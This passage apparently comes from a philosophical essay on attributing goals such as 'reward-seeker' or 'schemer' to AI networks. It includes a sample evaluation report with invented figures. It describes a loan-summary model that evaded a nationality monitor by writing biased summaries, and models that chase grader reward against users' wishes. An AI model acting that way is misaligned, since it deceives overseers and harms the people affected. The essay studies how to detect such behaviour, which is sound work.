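Kripke's "skeptical solution" to his skeptic's challenge also gives up the search for a hidden fact. Kripke asks instead when people are entitled to say that Jones means addition by "plus". As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, they may say so when Jones's answers agree with theirs often enough, especially on simple sums, and his wrong answers look like slips in a shared procedure. Answering 5 to 68 + 57 does not look like a slip. Such judgments are useful because someone who wants five apples needs a grocer who counts as she does.

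It is unclear who the community would be for a network with frozen weights. Its trainers corrected it by changing the weights, and if they do so again they will have a different network. As Goldstein and Levinstein point out, a language model often adapts when a user corrects it during a conversation. But today's models don't keep the correction in the next conversation. Copies of the network can't correct one another either, because they all respond in the same way.

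Perhaps the community consists of the people who rely on the network, and they correct one another's descriptions of it. If someone says that the corridor agent wants coins, a colleague can object that it ran past one in plain view, which is like answering 5 to an addition problem. Missing a coin in thick fog would be more like forgetting to carry. These corrections give people a standard for using the word "wants", but the standard belongs to them rather than to the agent.

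Critics have called the skeptical solution incoherent, because a practice with correct and incorrect moves seems to require the facts about rules that the skeptic denies. The objection is less serious for AI goals, because an investigator can doubt that there are facts about a network's goals while assuming that people follow rules.

### A sample report

Whichever of these views is right, an investigator can report the goals that remain, the tests that ruled out the others, the situations those tests covered, and what the remaining goals would lead to in situations where a mistake would be serious. The example below uses invented numbers to show what such a report could look like for the corridor agent after one test with the coin moved.

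> This report covers one trained agent with fixed weights. In training, the coin always lay at the right-hand end. The investigators put the coin on a ledge halfway along 200 well-lit corridors, each 20 to 50 steps long. The agent reached the right-hand end in 197 of them and touched the coin in 12. It touched an invisible coin in 11 of 200, so most of the 12 were probably accidents. It climbed the same kind of ledge in 98 of 100 corridors where that was the only way forward. If the agent can recognize a coin on a ledge, which nobody has checked, this is strong evidence against the goal of getting the coin wherever it lies. The agent may want to touch the end wall, to get as far right as possible, or to get points that it wrongly expects at the right-hand end. It may instead have only a habit of running right, or a goal that depends on some condition these corridors did not vary. The test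 did not cover dark corridors, longer corridors, or corridors where the way to the right-hand end begins with a detour to the left. In corridors like those tested, the agent will probably leave behind most coins that are out of its way. If a corridor ends in a drop instead of a wall, an agent that wants to get as far right as possible, or has a habit of running right, may run over the edge, so this agent needs further tests before it is used in such corridors.

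The report describes what the owners can expect in familiar corridors, because the main explanations predict the same behavior there, but it doesn't name a goal. To test the explanations where their predictions differ, it recommends removing the end wall somewhere safe.

It also keeps explanations that may be improbable. Suppose there is a 3 percent chance that the agent would run over the edge, and the fall would destroy a $100,000 robot. The expected loss from putting the robot in such a corridor is $3,000, which may well be more than the cost of a test. The same reasoning applies to a model that might be a schemer, but the stakes are much larger.

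### When a label is warranted

None of the labels "saint", "reward-seeker" and "schemer" strictly applies to a heuristic policy, but one might still describe the policy well if it has a large enough set of habits that together consistently track one outcome. In *Reading Mother Nature's Mind*, Millikan (2021) observes that alligators handle most situations with a few simple tricks, whereas what she calls real rationality involves responding to the same immediate situation in different, helpful ways depending on the wider context. An investigator can look for this in a network by keeping the task the same and changing the wider context.

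To test whether a model is a reward-seeker, the investigator could change what the grader rewards. Suppose the model writes short answers when it learns that the grader rewards them, and switches to long ones when the grader rewards those instead. If it also adapts this way in unfamiliar kinds of task, even against the user's wishes, "reward-seeker" is a fair summary of its behavior. At least for an interpretationist, the label would be fair even if many separate mechanisms produced that behavior.

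To call a model a schemer, an investigator has to show that it acts because of what its overseers will believe. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) gives the example of a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then goes out and plays. The dog may be trying to fool its owner, or it may have learned only that whining opens the door. If it keeps whining at an owner who clearly doesn't believe it, the second explanation looks more likely.

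Smith and colleagues describe a similar case in a model that summarized loan applications. Training rewarded it for favoring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalized any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe disfavored applicants more critically, which the monitor didn't catch. It may have planned this or acquired a reflex, and they consider the reflex more likely because the training was so narrow. Role-play is another complication, because a model told to play a deceptive character may just be following instructions. Calling either model a schemer would also require evidence that it was seeking power.

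"Saint" is the hardest label to justify. The model would have to give up reward when it conflicts with the trainers' intentions, and do so while believing that nobody is checking. Santos-Grueiro's theorem implies that passing tests the model can recognize will never be enough to justify the label.

When the evidence covers only some situations, a conditional statement is more accurate. For example, an investigator can write that the model that cared about cheating only in coding tasks acts as a reward-seeker would when an automatic grader scores its code, and as a saint would in the conversations tested. This wording fits Summerfield and colleagues' request that researchers avoid unwarranted mentalistic language.

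Such a statement is informative only where the three kinds of model would behave differently. "In training it acts as a schemer would" may be true even of a perfect saint, because the two can behave the same way in training. The investigator should also define "situations of this kind" before looking at new cases. Otherwise anyone can explain away an exception by changing the definition to exclude it.

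### Whether conditional labels explain anything

Millikan's objection to Dennett also applies to conditional labels. Knowing that a system fits a pattern lets us predict its behavior but doesn't explain it. If every boy in a room was born on a weekday and Johnny is one of them, we can infer that he was born on a weekday, but not why. Likewise, the label "acts like a reward-seeker in coding tasks" doesn't explain why a model cheated on a particular coding task.

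Millikan adds that even the prediction needs support. Suppose the visible corner of a sheet of paper has ink marks that resemble the streets around a friend's house in Stockholm. We would expect the rest of the sheet to show the rest of Stockholm only if we thought someone had drawn a map. Similarly, a few cases of cheating are a reason to expect more only if something produces the pattern. In animals, she argues, natural selection produces rational behavior, which gives us a reason to expect that behavior to continue.

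A defender of conditional labels can reply that the labels describe the behavior that needs explaining. Calling the model a reward-seeker without the condition explains no more if the only evidence is the same cheating. An investigator can report further findings as separate claims, each with its own evidence, such as that training rewarded cheating or that suppressing some feature inside the network stops the cheating. Such evidence also gives a reason to expect cheating in tasks like those in training, which answers part of Millikan's second point.

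The reply works less well if someone plans to change the network. The same conditional statements about behavior were true of the two agents that stored the same values in different weights, but the agents behaved differently after one more training step. A report based on behavior alone should therefore state that it does not cover the network after further training.
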